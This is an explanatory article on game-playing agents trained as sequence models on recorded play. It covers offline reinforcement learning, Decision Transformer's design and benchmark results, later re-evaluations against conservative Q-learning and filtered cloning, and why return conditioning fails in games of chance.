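# Game-playing agents trained as sequence models on recorded play, from Decision Transformer to Gato

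## How an agent can learn to play from recordings

Since 2021 researchers have trained game-playing agents in much the same way as language models. A neural network reads recordings of earlier play and learns to predict the next action. The network is usually a transformer, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent of this kind that also receives a score to aim for. Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022, uses one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to play Atari games, move a robot arm and hold conversations. Neither agent searches through possible futures before it acts.

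### Rewards and returns

The terms used to describe these agents come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to act for reward. In reinforcement learning, a game is a loop in which the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on the screen, and chooses an action, such as pushing the joystick left. The action produces a reward, often the points just scored, and a new observation. An observation may show only part of the state, which is the full situation of the game. An episode is one run from start to finish. A trajectory is the record of a stretch of play, with its observations, actions and rewards in order. The policy is the rule that maps what the agent has seen to its next action, and in modern agents it is a neural network.

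The return is the total reward collected over an episode. The return-to-go at a given step is the reward still to be collected from that step to the end. Suppose an episode lasts five steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| Return-to-go | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The return is 5, and so is the return-to-go at step 1. Each later entry is the previous one minus the reward just received, so the return-to-go rises from 3 to 4 after the loss at step 4. The return-to-go is unknown during play, but it can be computed for every step once the episode is over, so it can serve as a label in training.

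Points mean different things in different games, so researchers often report a human-normalised score, on which random play scores 0% and a reference human scores 100%. If random play earns 10 points and the human earns 110, an agent with 60 points scores 50%.

### Three ways to use the same recordings

Most reinforcement learning lets the agent play while it learns. Offline reinforcement learning has the same goal, the highest possible reward, but the agent gets only a fixed set of recordings and does not play during training. Take an invented treasure hunt with three recordings:

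- From the gate, a player turns right and finds 3 points. The episode ends.
- From the gate, a player turns left and reaches a bridge (0 points), then goes north into a pit (0 points).
- From the cellar, a player climbs to the same bridge (0 points), then goes south and finds 10 points.

The agent will start at the gate. Its best course is left and then south, for 10 points, and no recording contains it.

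Behaviour cloning is supervised learning of the recorded actions. The network receives an observation, and training raises the probability of whatever the recorded player did next, without using rewards. At the gate one player went right and one left, and at the bridge one went north and one south. An agent that copies them faithfully and looks only at its current position takes each direction half the time and averages 4 points (half the time it finds 3, a quarter of the time 10). Filtered behaviour cloning trains on only the best episodes. If the designer discards the recording that ended in the pit, the agent always turns right at the gate and gets 3 points, which in this case is worse than copying every player.

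Temporal-difference learning uses the rewards. It learns the value of a state or action, meaning the reward that should follow, from the estimated value of the state that comes next. In the common version called Q-learning, training pulls the value Q of action a in state s towards this target:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ can make later rewards count for less, but this example sets it to 1, so they count in full. South at the bridge is worth 10 and north is worth 0, so left at the gate is worth 0 + 10 = 10 and right is worth 3. The agent turns left, then goes south, and collects 10 points, a score no recorded player reached from the gate. Combining good parts of different mediocre trajectories in this way is called stitching.

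A world model is a learned predictor of the observations and rewards that follow from given actions. From the treasure-hunt recordings, it would learn that going left at the gate leads to the bridge and that going south at the bridge gives a reward of 10. The agent can then plan, which means choosing an action by comparing predicted futures. At the gate, it runs the model along each route and gets 3 for right, 0 for left then north, and 10 for left then south, so it turns left. Planning also stitches, and it needs no table of values prepared in advance, but the agent has to compare futures again at every move.

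### Why fixed recordings are hard to learn from

Suppose a player at the bridge could also jump, but no recorded player ever did. The value network still outputs a number for jumping. If that number happens to be 14, the maximum in the formula picks it, so the bridge seems to be worth 14, and so does turning left at the gate. The error spreads backward in this way to every route that leads to the bridge. An agent that could play would jump, land in the water and correct the estimate, but an agent with only the recordings can't discover the mistake. The errors don't cancel out either, because the maximum selects the guesses that are too high.

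*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this problem extrapolation error and proposes that the agent choose only actions likely to occur in the data. *SMAC* (2026) sorts most later remedies into three groups: training the policy to stay close to the recorded actions, keeping unseen actions out of the target, and "pessimism", which lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions. The drawback of all of them is that if jumping really were worth 20 points, a cautious agent would never discover it. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Levine, Kumar and colleagues describe the difficulty as one of "what if" questions, because a policy can do better than the recorded players only by doing something they did not do, which is where the data give the least guidance.

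Overestimated values are probably not the whole reason that agents have trouble learning from recordings. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes experiments with pairs of identical networks. In each pair, an active network learned by playing, while a passive one learned only from the data that the active one produced. The passive network generally failed to learn adequately, even though the same data were good enough for the active one. After 100 million training steps, the two rated different actions highest in more than 75% of states, on average across 57 Atari games. Yet the passive network strongly overestimated some values in only about 12 of those games.

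Behaviour cloning avoids the maximum, but its mistakes can compound. A copied policy that makes one mistake can land in a situation that no recorded player faced, where it is likely to make another. Levine and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which every recorded action is optimal and the copy errs at a rate ε on situations like those in the data. Over an episode of H steps, the best available upper bound on the number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If an expert can also label the correct actions in situations the copy reaches, the bound grows with Hε. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the first expression comes to 100 mistakes, one at every step, and the second to one. These are worst-case bounds, and in many games a player can recover from a mistake.

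Several later Atari agents trained on the DQN-replay dataset, which Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) made for *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A deep Q-network (DQN) is an agent that applies Q-learning to Atari games with a neural network. They trained five DQN agents from scratch on each of 60 games and stored everything the agents experienced, so the recordings range from first clumsy attempts to the play of a fully trained agent. Each agent played for 200 million frames and chose an action every fourth frame, which gives 50 million transitions (observation, action, reward, next observation) per agent and 300 sets of recordings in all. At each step there was a 25% chance that the game would repeat the previous action instead of the one chosen, which makes it hard to win by replaying a memorised sequence of moves.

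Q-learning from these recordings alone worked better than earlier papers had suggested. With the original DQN algorithm and the original number of training updates, offline agents fell short of the fully trained DQN in all but a few games. With five times as many updates, a method that trains random mixtures of many value estimates beat the trained DQN in 49 of the 60 games. Its median score was 123.8%, on a scale where 100% is the trained DQN, not a human. Agarwal and colleagues credit the size and variety of the recordings as well as the choice of algorithm. That fits the treasure hunt example, since a dataset full of beginners' mistakes would already include a jump off the bridge. Chen and colleagues later made the task harder by using only 1% of the transitions, or 500,000 per game.

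### What a transformer adds

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word. In a game, it can represent an image or part of an image, an action, or a number such as a reward. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and every layer updates that list by mixing in the lists of earlier tokens, weighted by how well they match. This lets an agent connect a key it picked up earlier with a door now on the screen, if both are inside the context window, which is the span of recent tokens the network receives at once. The network can't use anything older to choose the next action.

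The network is trained to predict the next token. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible token, and training raises the probability of the one that came next in the recording. If the input holds only observations and actions, and the network is trained to predict only the actions, this is behaviour cloning that also uses earlier steps. If the network must also predict future observations and rewards, it becomes a world model. During play, the agent adds its chosen action and the game's next observation to the sequence, and the network predicts again.

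### Where foresight can enter

Next-token prediction doesn't require an agent to consider the consequences of its actions. Whether it does so anyway is hard to discuss, partly because researchers use the word "planning" for several different things, as *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) points out. Foresight can enter at three places.

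**Search at play time** is planning in the narrow sense defined above. The standard example is MuZero, an agent that learns its own model of a game. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the main advantage of this kind of planning is that behaviour can adapt quickly if the model is accurate. The search takes computing time at every move.

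In **imagination training**, the world model generates imaginary episodes and the policy trains on them. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents this as a way to avoid slow search, since the computation happens before the game. Dyna, a method from 1990, already mixed real and imagined experience. In the treasure hunt, the policy would practise the route from the gate to the south bank many times inside the model, then turn left in the real game without comparing options. It would also learn the model's mistakes, including any about jumping.

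A network with no separate world model or search procedure might still look ahead by working out future moves in its internal layers. Bush and colleagues set three conditions for this: the network forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They found evidence of all three in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. But that network learned by playing, over 250 million steps, and it is designed to perform several rounds of computation per move. A transformer trained on recordings may or may not do anything similar.

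Watching an agent avoid a trap ten moves away does not show how it did so. The agent may have run a search, practised in a simulation, looked ahead internally, or copied players who had thought ahead themselves.

### Making the desired reward an input

Behaviour cloning copies bad play along with good, and filtering throws much of the data away. In 2019 two groups independently proposed keeping all the data and giving the network an extra input, the reward that followed each action, known as the return. A policy trained this way is called return-conditioned. At play time, the user sets this input to a high return.

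*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019; drafts from December 2017 onward) described the idea as the reverse of an ordinary value network, which takes an action and predicts reward. The new network takes a command of the form "get so much reward within so much time" and outputs an action. Every stretch of past play is a correct example of obeying some command. In the five-step episode above, the action at step 3 is a correct answer to "collect 3 points in the next 3 steps". Schmidhuber calculated that a single trial of 1,000 steps yields about half a million such examples.

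*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the principle with a game small enough for a lookup table. At the start, one action earns 2 points but leads to an unavoidable loss of 1, while the other earns 1 point and ends the game. The table lists the first action for a target of 2 points in one step or 1 point in two steps, and the second action for a target of 1 point in one step. In larger games, a neural network replaces the table. After each move, the program reduces the target by the reward just received and the remaining time by one step.

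Srivastava and colleagues trained one agent on a simulated moon landing and told it what return to achieve. The requested and actual returns correlated at about 0.98, so the network was clearly using the number. Results were very inconsistent when they appended the command containing this number to the observation, and they switched to layers in which the command multiplies other signals, which makes it hard for the network to ignore. They also acknowledged that the method is limited in games of chance, where a past success shows only that an action can lead to a given return.

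Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, began by observing that mediocre play is an ideal example for an agent whose target is a mediocre score. They tried two kinds of target: the return, and the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the value expected from that state. In both groups' main experiments, the agent still played during training. It aimed for high returns, recorded what it achieved, and trained again on the results.

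In 2019, Kumar and colleagues also tested their agents on fixed recordings, with a million transitions per task from a partly trained player. The agent conditioned on the return did about as well as plain behaviour cloning. The agent conditioned on the advantage beat the player that made the recordings, but computing the advantage required a learned value function, which they trained with a temporal-difference method. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that asking for a high return has since had most of its success in combination with transformers.

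## Decision Transformer: naming a score and predicting the actions

Decision Transformer is the best-known return-conditioned agent. Chen and colleagues built it from a small version of the language model GPT, without a value network or world model, and trained it entirely on recorded play. They reported that it matched or beat the best value-learning offline methods on Atari games, simulated robots and a small puzzle. Later experiments confirmed some of these results, but also showed that one comparison was mismatched and that a much simpler method often does as well.

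### The input and the loss

Each step of a recording becomes three tokens: the return-to-go R̂, the observation s and the action a. The network receives them in this order:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, R̂₃, s₃, …

In the five-step episode from the previous section, the first three returns-to-go were 5, 5 and 3. To predict the third action, the network receives, in order, 5, the first observation, the first action, 5, the second observation, the second action, 3 and the third observation. Chen and colleagues used the return-to-go instead of the plain reward because the action should depend on the score still to come, and past rewards don't contain that information.

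The context window holds the last K steps, or 3K tokens. K was 50 for Pong and 30 for the other Atari games. Since the agent acts on every fourth frame and the games run at 60 frames per second, 30 steps cover about two seconds of play. A small image network processes the screen, and a separate learned layer for each kind of token then produces a list of 128 numbers. The three tokens of a step also share a learned time stamp.

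At each observation, the network outputs a probability for every possible action. It has access to the current return-to-go and everything earlier in the window, but a mask hides the recorded action and all later tokens. For games with a fixed set of actions, the loss is

Loss = −(1/K) · Σ log p(aₜ | R̂₁, s₁, a₁, …, R̂ₜ, sₜ)

where the sum runs over the K steps in the window. A recorded action to which the network gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.9 adds only 0.11. For robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as the force on a joint, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded action.

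The network is trained only to predict actions. Chen and colleagues found that training it to predict observations or returns as well did not improve its play, so the standard version does not predict what will happen next.

### The loop during play

During play, a target supplied by the user takes the place of the return-to-go:

1. The user sets the target, for instance 90 points in Breakout, and the game supplies the first image.
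2. The network outputs an action.
3. The game carries out the action and returns a reward and a new image.
4. The program subtracts the reward from the target, adds the new target and image to the sequence, and goes back to step 2.

If the agent breaks a brick worth 1 point, the target drops from 90 to 89. The agent computes each action in a single pass through the network, without comparing possible futures.

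Someone has to choose the first target. For Atari, Chen and colleagues set it to about one or five times the highest return in the recordings, depending on the game. For most of the robots, they used an expert's score.

The window also contains the targets from earlier steps. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) argues that these are unnecessary because only the latest target carries information about the future that the network needs. Its version gives the transformer only the observations and actions, and supplies the current return-to-go separately.

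### Finding a short route from random walks

Chen and colleagues introduced the method with a shortest-path problem. An agent moves along the arrows of a graph and receives −1 at every node except the goal, so its return is minus the number of moves. Here is a smaller version with four ordinary nodes, A to D, and a goal G. The recordings contain two random walks:

| Walk | Returns-to-go along the way |
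|---|---|
| A → B → C → G | −3, −2, −1, 0 |
| D → B → G | −2, −1, 0 |

The shortest route from A is A → B → G, which neither walk contains. The only recorded move from A leads to B. At B, the walker went to C when the return-to-go was −2 and straight to G when it was −1. An agent given a return-to-go of −1 at B therefore reaches the goal in two moves from A, provided the network treats B the same way regardless of which node came before it.

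In this experiment the network generated the return-to-go itself. Chen and colleagues trained it to predict returns as well as actions, then shifted the predictions towards short routes. They gave a route of k moves the weight 11 − k, raised that weight to the tenth power, and multiplied the result by the network's probability for that route. At B, the weights are 10¹⁰ for the direct route and 9¹⁰ for the detour. If the network gave both routes equal probability, the weighting raises the direct route's probability from 50% to 74%.

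The ordinary loop, by contrast, only subtracts rewards from the target. If a user asked for −3 at A, the target at B would be −2, and the agent would take the detour through C. Asking for −2 at A might work, but no recorded walk from A achieved that, so the result would depend on how the network generalises. Chen and colleagues did not use the tilted predictions in their other experiments.

The full test used a random graph with 20 nodes and 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each. The network's routes were nearly as short as possible. Of these routes, 15.8% combined segments from different walks in new ways, and the rest already appeared in the recordings. This much overlap is unsurprising, since the walks contain 10,000 moves on a graph with at most 380 arrows.

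### Four Atari games

The main comparison in the larger tests was with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a temporal-difference method designed to make pessimistic value estimates. During training, CQL lowers the estimated values of all actions and raises those of the recorded actions back up. In the treasure hunt from the previous section, this would lower the value of the jump that no player had tried.

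Chen and colleagues tested agents on four Atari games. They trained each agent on 1% of the DQN-replay data, three times with different random seeds. The cloning agent in the table is the same transformer without the return-to-go. Scores are human-normalised percentages, and the number after ± is the standard deviation across the three runs.

| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | Cloning |
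|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 ± 97.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 ± 61.7 |
| Qbert | 15.4 ± 11.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 ± 14.7 |
| Pong | 106.1 ± 8.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 ± 20.0 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 ± 0.3 |
| Average of the four | 97.9 | 107.2 | 60.9 |

Chen and colleagues describe their agent as competitive with CQL in three of the four games. In Qbert it scored 15.4 against CQL's 104.2 and did no better than plain behavior cloning. In Seaquest every agent scored close to random play, so its 0.8-point lead over CQL means little.

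Decision Transformer's win in Breakout is also uncertain. It leads CQL by 56 points, but its scores have a standard deviation of 97.5 across three runs, which makes the standard error of its average about 56 points too. The table doesn't show how much CQL's scores vary between runs, because Chen and colleagues copied them from an earlier paper.

Two other value-based methods did far worse on so little data, and Decision Transformer was a large improvement over both. One of them, based on random mixtures of value estimates, had beaten the fully trained DQN in most games when it learned from all the recordings. With only 1% of the recordings, it scored 8.9 in Breakout and 0.5 in Pong.

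*Decision Transformer vs. Decision Mamba* (2024) reports a rerun with windows of 10, 30 and 50 steps. Decision Transformer scored between 208 and 267 in Breakout, again with wide spreads, and between 0 and about 9 in Qbert, so the earlier failure in Qbert was not a one-off. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, another kind of sequence network, raised the scores to at least 340 in Breakout and at least 22 in Qbert, which suggests that the method does not need a transformer.

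### Why earlier steps help

Chen and colleagues also cut the window to a single step. The score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong, but hardly changed in Qbert.

The size of the drop is surprising because each observation already contains four consecutive frames, enough to show which way the ball is moving. Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier steps help the network identify which player it is imitating. The recorded players range from beginners to skilled agents, and the last 30 moves can show which kind is playing.

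The benefit of a longer window depends on the task. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that lengthening the window to as many as 64 steps helped in Atari games, but that a window longer than one step did not help on simulated robots.

### Simulated robots and a mismatched comparison

The robot tests come from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning. Three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, have to move forward, and a score of 100 is expert level. Each robot has three sets of recordings. "Medium" comes from a player about a third as good as the expert, "medium-replay" from that player's whole training history, and "medium-expert" from the medium player and the expert together.

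On these nine tasks, the scores that Chen and colleagues reported average 74.7 for Decision Transformer, 63.9 for CQL and 47.7 for cloning. They also ran three tasks with Reacher, a simulated arm that has to reach a goal. Including those tasks lowers the averages to 69.2, 54.2 and 46.4.

The lead over CQL on the nine tasks came from a mismatch. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, pointed out that the CQL scores belonged to an older version of D4RL, on which agents generally score lower. On Hopper's medium-replay recordings, CQL scored 48.6 in the old version and 95.0 in the new one, where Decision Transformer scored 82.7. Dividing the nine-task totals by nine gives these averages:

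| Method | Chen and colleagues | Kostrikov and colleagues, new version for all |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 63.9 | 77.6 |
| Implicit Q-learning | not tested | 76.9 |
| Cloning the best 10% | not in this comparison | 74.0 |
| Cloning everything | 47.7 | 51.9 |

Decision Transformer's 11-point lead over CQL became a 3-point deficit. Bhargava and colleagues later ran both agents themselves with five seeds and found a similar gap, with CQL scoring 83.6 and Decision Transformer 77.5.

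Implicit Q-learning, proposed by Kostrikov and colleagues, never evaluates unseen actions. Instead of taking the maximum value over all actions, it estimates a value near the top of the range for recorded actions. It uses a lopsided squared error, which can penalise an estimate nine times as heavily for being too low as for being too high.

At the bridge in the treasure hunt, the two recorded actions are worth 0 and 10. Their average is 5, but with the nine-to-one penalty the best estimate is 9, close to the maximum of 10. The calculation doesn't use the value of jumping. The policy then learns to copy the recorded actions, with more weight on those worth more than the estimate.

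### Rewards that arrive late

Decision Transformer has a clearer advantage when the reward comes long after the action that earned it. Chen and colleagues tested this in Key-to-Door, a small grid world with three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, crosses an empty second room, and finds a door in the third. Reaching the door brings a reward only if the agent took the key. The recorded players moved at random, and the agents succeeded this often:

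| Method | 1,000 recordings | 10,000 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 71.8% | 94.6% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Cloning everything | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Cloning only successful episodes | 69.9% | 95.1% |
| Random play | 3.1% | 3.1% |

Temporal-difference learning has to pass the value of reaching the door backward one step at a time until it gets to the key. Decision Transformer avoids this because the return-to-go labels every action in a successful episode as part of a success. But simply discarding the failed episodes also identifies those actions. If random play succeeds 3.1% of the time, 1,000 recordings contain about 30 successes, and copying those worked as well as training on all 1,000 with the return as an input.

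Chen and colleagues also changed Hopper so that the whole return arrived at the last step. On the medium-expert recordings, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while Decision Transformer's fell only from 107.6 to 107.3. Bhargava and colleagues repeated this test on all nine tasks. CQL's average score fell from 83.6 to 40.8, while Decision Transformer's fell only from 77.5 to 76.6.

For Key-to-Door, Chen and colleagues also built a version that predicts the return as well as the action. Its estimated chance of success changed during the episode in response to events such as picking up the key. Its attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, were high around the key and the door. Chen and colleagues conclude that a transformer can also serve as an accurate critic, a network that estimates how well an episode will end. This version did not use its estimates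 to compare actions.

### How closely the score follows the target

If the target score controls the agent, lowering it should produce weaker play. Chen and colleagues varied the target over a wide range and found that it correlated strongly with the achieved return on every task. In Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker, the two were almost equal. In Seaquest, the agent could exceed the best return in the recordings when given a target above it.

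In other tests, the agent's reward matched the target much less closely. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024), Tanaka, Abe and colleagues trained Decision Transformer on recordings of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and ran 100 episodes for each target. The remaining target ended far below zero every time, so the agent collected much more reward than the user had asked for.

Tanaka and colleagues found that the first layer gave most of its attention to observations and little to the returns. They redesigned the network so that its output has to depend on the target, partly by letting the return scale the other signals, much as Srivastava and colleagues had done in 2019. The new design reduced the average gap between target and result by 54.9% on robots and 34.4% on Atari.

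The recordings also limit which scores the network can reach. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) trained a simpler return-conditioned network on Walker recordings from one medium and one expert player. A target return of 100 produced about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. The achieved scores matched one player or the other, with none in between. The target seemed to determine which player the network copied, and Emmons and colleagues compare this to filtering the recordings without an explicit filter.

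### Is it only cloning of the best episodes?

Chen and colleagues raised this question themselves and introduced percentile behaviour cloning, a form of filtered cloning that ranks episodes by return and trains on only the top 10%, 25% or 40% of the data. They compared it with Decision Transformer on the medium and medium-replay recordings of all four robots. Cloning the top 10% averaged 56.7 and the scores listed for Decision Transformer average 54.9, so on these robots setting a high target did no better than filtering the data by return.

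The Atari results were different:

| Game | Decision Transformer | Best 10% | Best 25% | Best 40% | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

On Atari, copying only the best 10% of the data worked worse than copying all of it, probably because that left just 50,000 of the 500,000 transitions, which is very little for a network that has to learn from screen images. Decision Transformer can learn what the screen shows from every episode, including the bad ones, and use the return to tell good play from bad.

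Chen and colleagues also objected that filtering is unrealistic, because finding the best percentage requires testing agents in the real game. The objection is fair, but return conditioning has a similar problem. Emmons and colleagues had to tune the target return for every task, and they call choosing it without playing the game an important open problem.

To separate the effect of the return from that of the transformer, Emmons and colleagues gave the target return to an ordinary network with two hidden layers and no memory of earlier steps. Over twelve sets of robot recordings, including some from random play, this network averaged a score of 54.7, compared with 57.0 for Decision Transformer, 56.2 for filtered cloning and 63.0 for CQL. On these tasks, the simpler network achieved most of Decision Transformer's performance.

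Bhargava and colleagues tested the transformer with and without the return on Robomimic, a set of recordings of simulated robot arms, using a window of one step. On machine-made recordings of mixed quality, with a reward only for success, including the return raised the success rate from 49% to 93% on a task with a can and from 78% to 96% on lifting a cube. On recordings from one skilled person, it changed the success rate by less than two percentage points on every task. The return helps when the recordings mix good and bad play, which is also when a filter helps.

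### The 2025 re-evaluations

Bhargava and colleagues compared Decision Transformer with CQL and plain cloning, and concluded that it was the best choice when rewards are rare or the recordings are poor. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) adds filtered cloning to the same comparison.

Omori and colleagues used the nine robot tasks with the whole return moved to the last step. Their filter kept the 10% of episodes with the highest returns, and they trained a small ordinary network on the actions in those episodes. They also trained Decision Transformer on the filtered recordings, to test whether it benefits from poor episodes. The averages over five seeds were:

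| Method | Average over nine tasks |
|---|---|
| Filtered cloning | 78.2 |
| Decision Transformer | 75.4 |
| Decision Transformer on filtered recordings | 72.9 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 40.8 |
| Cloning everything | 38.7 |

Filtered cloning scored higher on seven of the nine tasks, but the averages differ by only 3 points and the typical standard deviation between runs was about 6, so the results suggest a tie more than a win. Even a tie counts against Decision Transformer, which had about twice as many parameters and took about three times as long to train. However, Decision Transformer performed somewhat worse when Omori and colleagues removed the weaker episodes, so it probably learns something from them.

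The results on robot arms were just as close. Filtered cloning succeeded in 89% of attempts, Decision Transformer in 86%, and Decision Transformer on filtered recordings in 91%. Each figure is the agent's best result during training.

Omori and colleagues explain the similarity with a thought experiment. If the return is removed and the observations already contain everything relevant, Decision Transformer should behave like plain cloning. If the only reward comes at the end, the return-to-go is the same number at every step, so it labels the whole episode as good or bad. Asking for a high number then amounts to asking for play like that in the good episodes.

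In *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Caunhye and Jeewa (2025) report a result more favourable to Decision Transformer. They trained Decision Transformer, CQL and implicit Q-learning on four sets of Ant recordings, with four seeds each. One version gave rewards at every step, and the other gave each episode a reward of 1 if its return was in the top quarter and 0 otherwise.

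| Recordings and rewards | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert, final label only | 120.6 ± 1.1 | 103.4 ± 15.5 | 86.0 ± 21.2 |
| Medium-expert, reward at every step | 90.2 ± 3.4 | 107.0 ± 21.2 | 124.2 ± 5.8 |
| Average of all four sets, final label only | 98.5 | 96.9 | 83.3 |
| Average of all four sets, reward at every step | 97.2 | 105.4 | 110.6 |

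On the medium-expert recordings, Decision Transformer did much better with less information about rewards. Caunhye and Jeewa credit the transformer's ability to connect a late reward with the actions that earned it. A simpler explanation may be that the labels already filter the recordings. The top quarter of episodes are marked with a 1, so setting the target to 1 directs the agent to copy that quarter. With ordinary rewards, the user has to find a target score that picks out the expert's play.

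This comparison did not include filtered cloning, so it can't show whether the transformer was needed. It also covers only one robot. Training took an average of 7.5 hours for Decision Transformer, 5 for CQL and 2 for implicit Q-learning.

### What remains of the original claim

On simulated robots, Decision Transformer is stable and scores close to good value-based agents when rewards are frequent and far above CQL when they come late. These results support the original claim that predicting actions can compete with learning values. They don't support a special role for the transformer, because filtered cloning does about as well in both cases with a smaller network. Omori and colleagues ask whether Decision Transformer is ever preferable, but they limit the question to robots with direct access to measurements such as joint positions.

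The case for Decision Transformer is stronger on Atari, which neither of the 2025 studies tested. Giving the model the return and a longer window both improved play in Breakout and Pong, and filtered cloning failed. But Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on only 1% of the recordings, where filtering leaves the least data to learn from. Bhargava and colleagues found that five times as much data raised Decision Transformer's average Atari score 2.5-fold, while a larger network alone did not improve it. A fair test would give filtered cloning the additional data too.

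Leaving out learned values also seems to lower scores. *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines the transformer with a learned value function and reports an average of 145.7 on the same four Atari games, versus 97.9 for Decision Transformer and 107.2 for CQL. Most of the gain comes from Breakout. In Qbert the combined agent scored 46.7, three times Decision Transformer's score but less than half of CQL's. Learned values matter even more in games of chance and in tasks that require stitching, where asking for a high return can fail no matter how much data the agent has.

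## Where asking for a high score fails

A return-conditioned agent does what recorded players did before they reached the requested score. This works badly if those players reached it by luck, or if the best course of action combines parts of several recordings. More data of the same kind solves neither problem. The problem of luck does not appear in the previous section's robot benchmarks, because a simulated robot responds to the same action in the same way every time.

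### Lucky wins look like good play

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem with a one-move gambling game that has three actions. The safe action always gives 1 point. The small gamble gains 1 point half the time and loses 6 otherwise, averaging −2.5. The third action also loses points on average, but it never gives exactly 1 point, so it doesn't matter here. The recorded player picks each action a third of the time.

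Suppose there are 600 recordings, 200 for each action. The safe action produces 200 episodes with a return of 1, and the small gamble produces about 100. An agent asked for a return of 1 copies the actions in these 300 episodes, so it gambles a third of the time. Its average return is

1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 ≈ −0.17

The agent loses points on average, although the safe action would deliver the requested score every time.

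With 6 million recordings, the counts become 2 million and 1 million, and the agent still gambles a third of the time. The network's prediction is correct, because a third of the players who scored 1 did gamble. The episodes in which the gamble lost 6 points carry a different label, so they don't affect what the agent does when the target is 1, and the gamble wins in every episode it copies. Filtered cloning has the same flaw if the filter keeps the episodes that scored 1.

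Paster and colleagues trained Decision Transformer on 100,000 random moves in this game. They tried different target returns, and the model's best average return was −0.02. CQL, which learns the average return of each action, scored a perfect 1.0.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high return in a game against an opponent may only mean that the recorded player was lucky and the opponent played badly. An earlier remedy labels each move with the return it would earn against the strongest possible opponent, but that label is accurate only if the game involves no chance.

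### The formula behind the mistake

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to work out what a return-conditioned network learns from unlimited data. Let β(a | s) be the probability that the recorded player takes action a in state s. Let P(g | s, a) be the probability that a return-to-go of g follows that action. An agent asked for g then chooses a with probability

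π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The denominator P(g | s) is the overall probability of a return-to-go of g from state s, and it makes the action probabilities add up to 1. The agent starts from how often the recorded player chose each action and shifts towards actions that often preceded the requested return.

In the gambling game, the recorded player scores 1 in half of all games. The formula gives 1/3 × (1/2) / (1/2) = 1/3 for the small gamble and 1/3 × 1 / (1/2) = 2/3 for the safe action. These proportions match the count above.

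The formula includes the probability that an action leads to one particular score, but not the action's average return. *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where this matters. A risky action scores 100 points with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, while a safe action always scores 10. An agent asked for 100 always takes the risky action, because no safe episode scored 100, and it gets 1 point on average. Plain cloning, which asks for no particular score, would do better, averaging 5.5 points if the recorded players chose each action half the time.

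A target of 10 would solve this problem, since only the safe action scores 10. But the user would have to know to ask for 10, and people usually ask for a score near or above the best in the recordings.

The danger comes more from the choice of target than from copying successful play. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that, in tasks that end in either success or failure, exactly copying the actions that preceded success never lowers the success rate. The size of the improvement depends on how much the recorded player's choice of action affected the outcome. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the player chose them equally often, copying the successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always choosing the better action would raise it to 50.5%, so the agent achieves only 1% of the possible gain.

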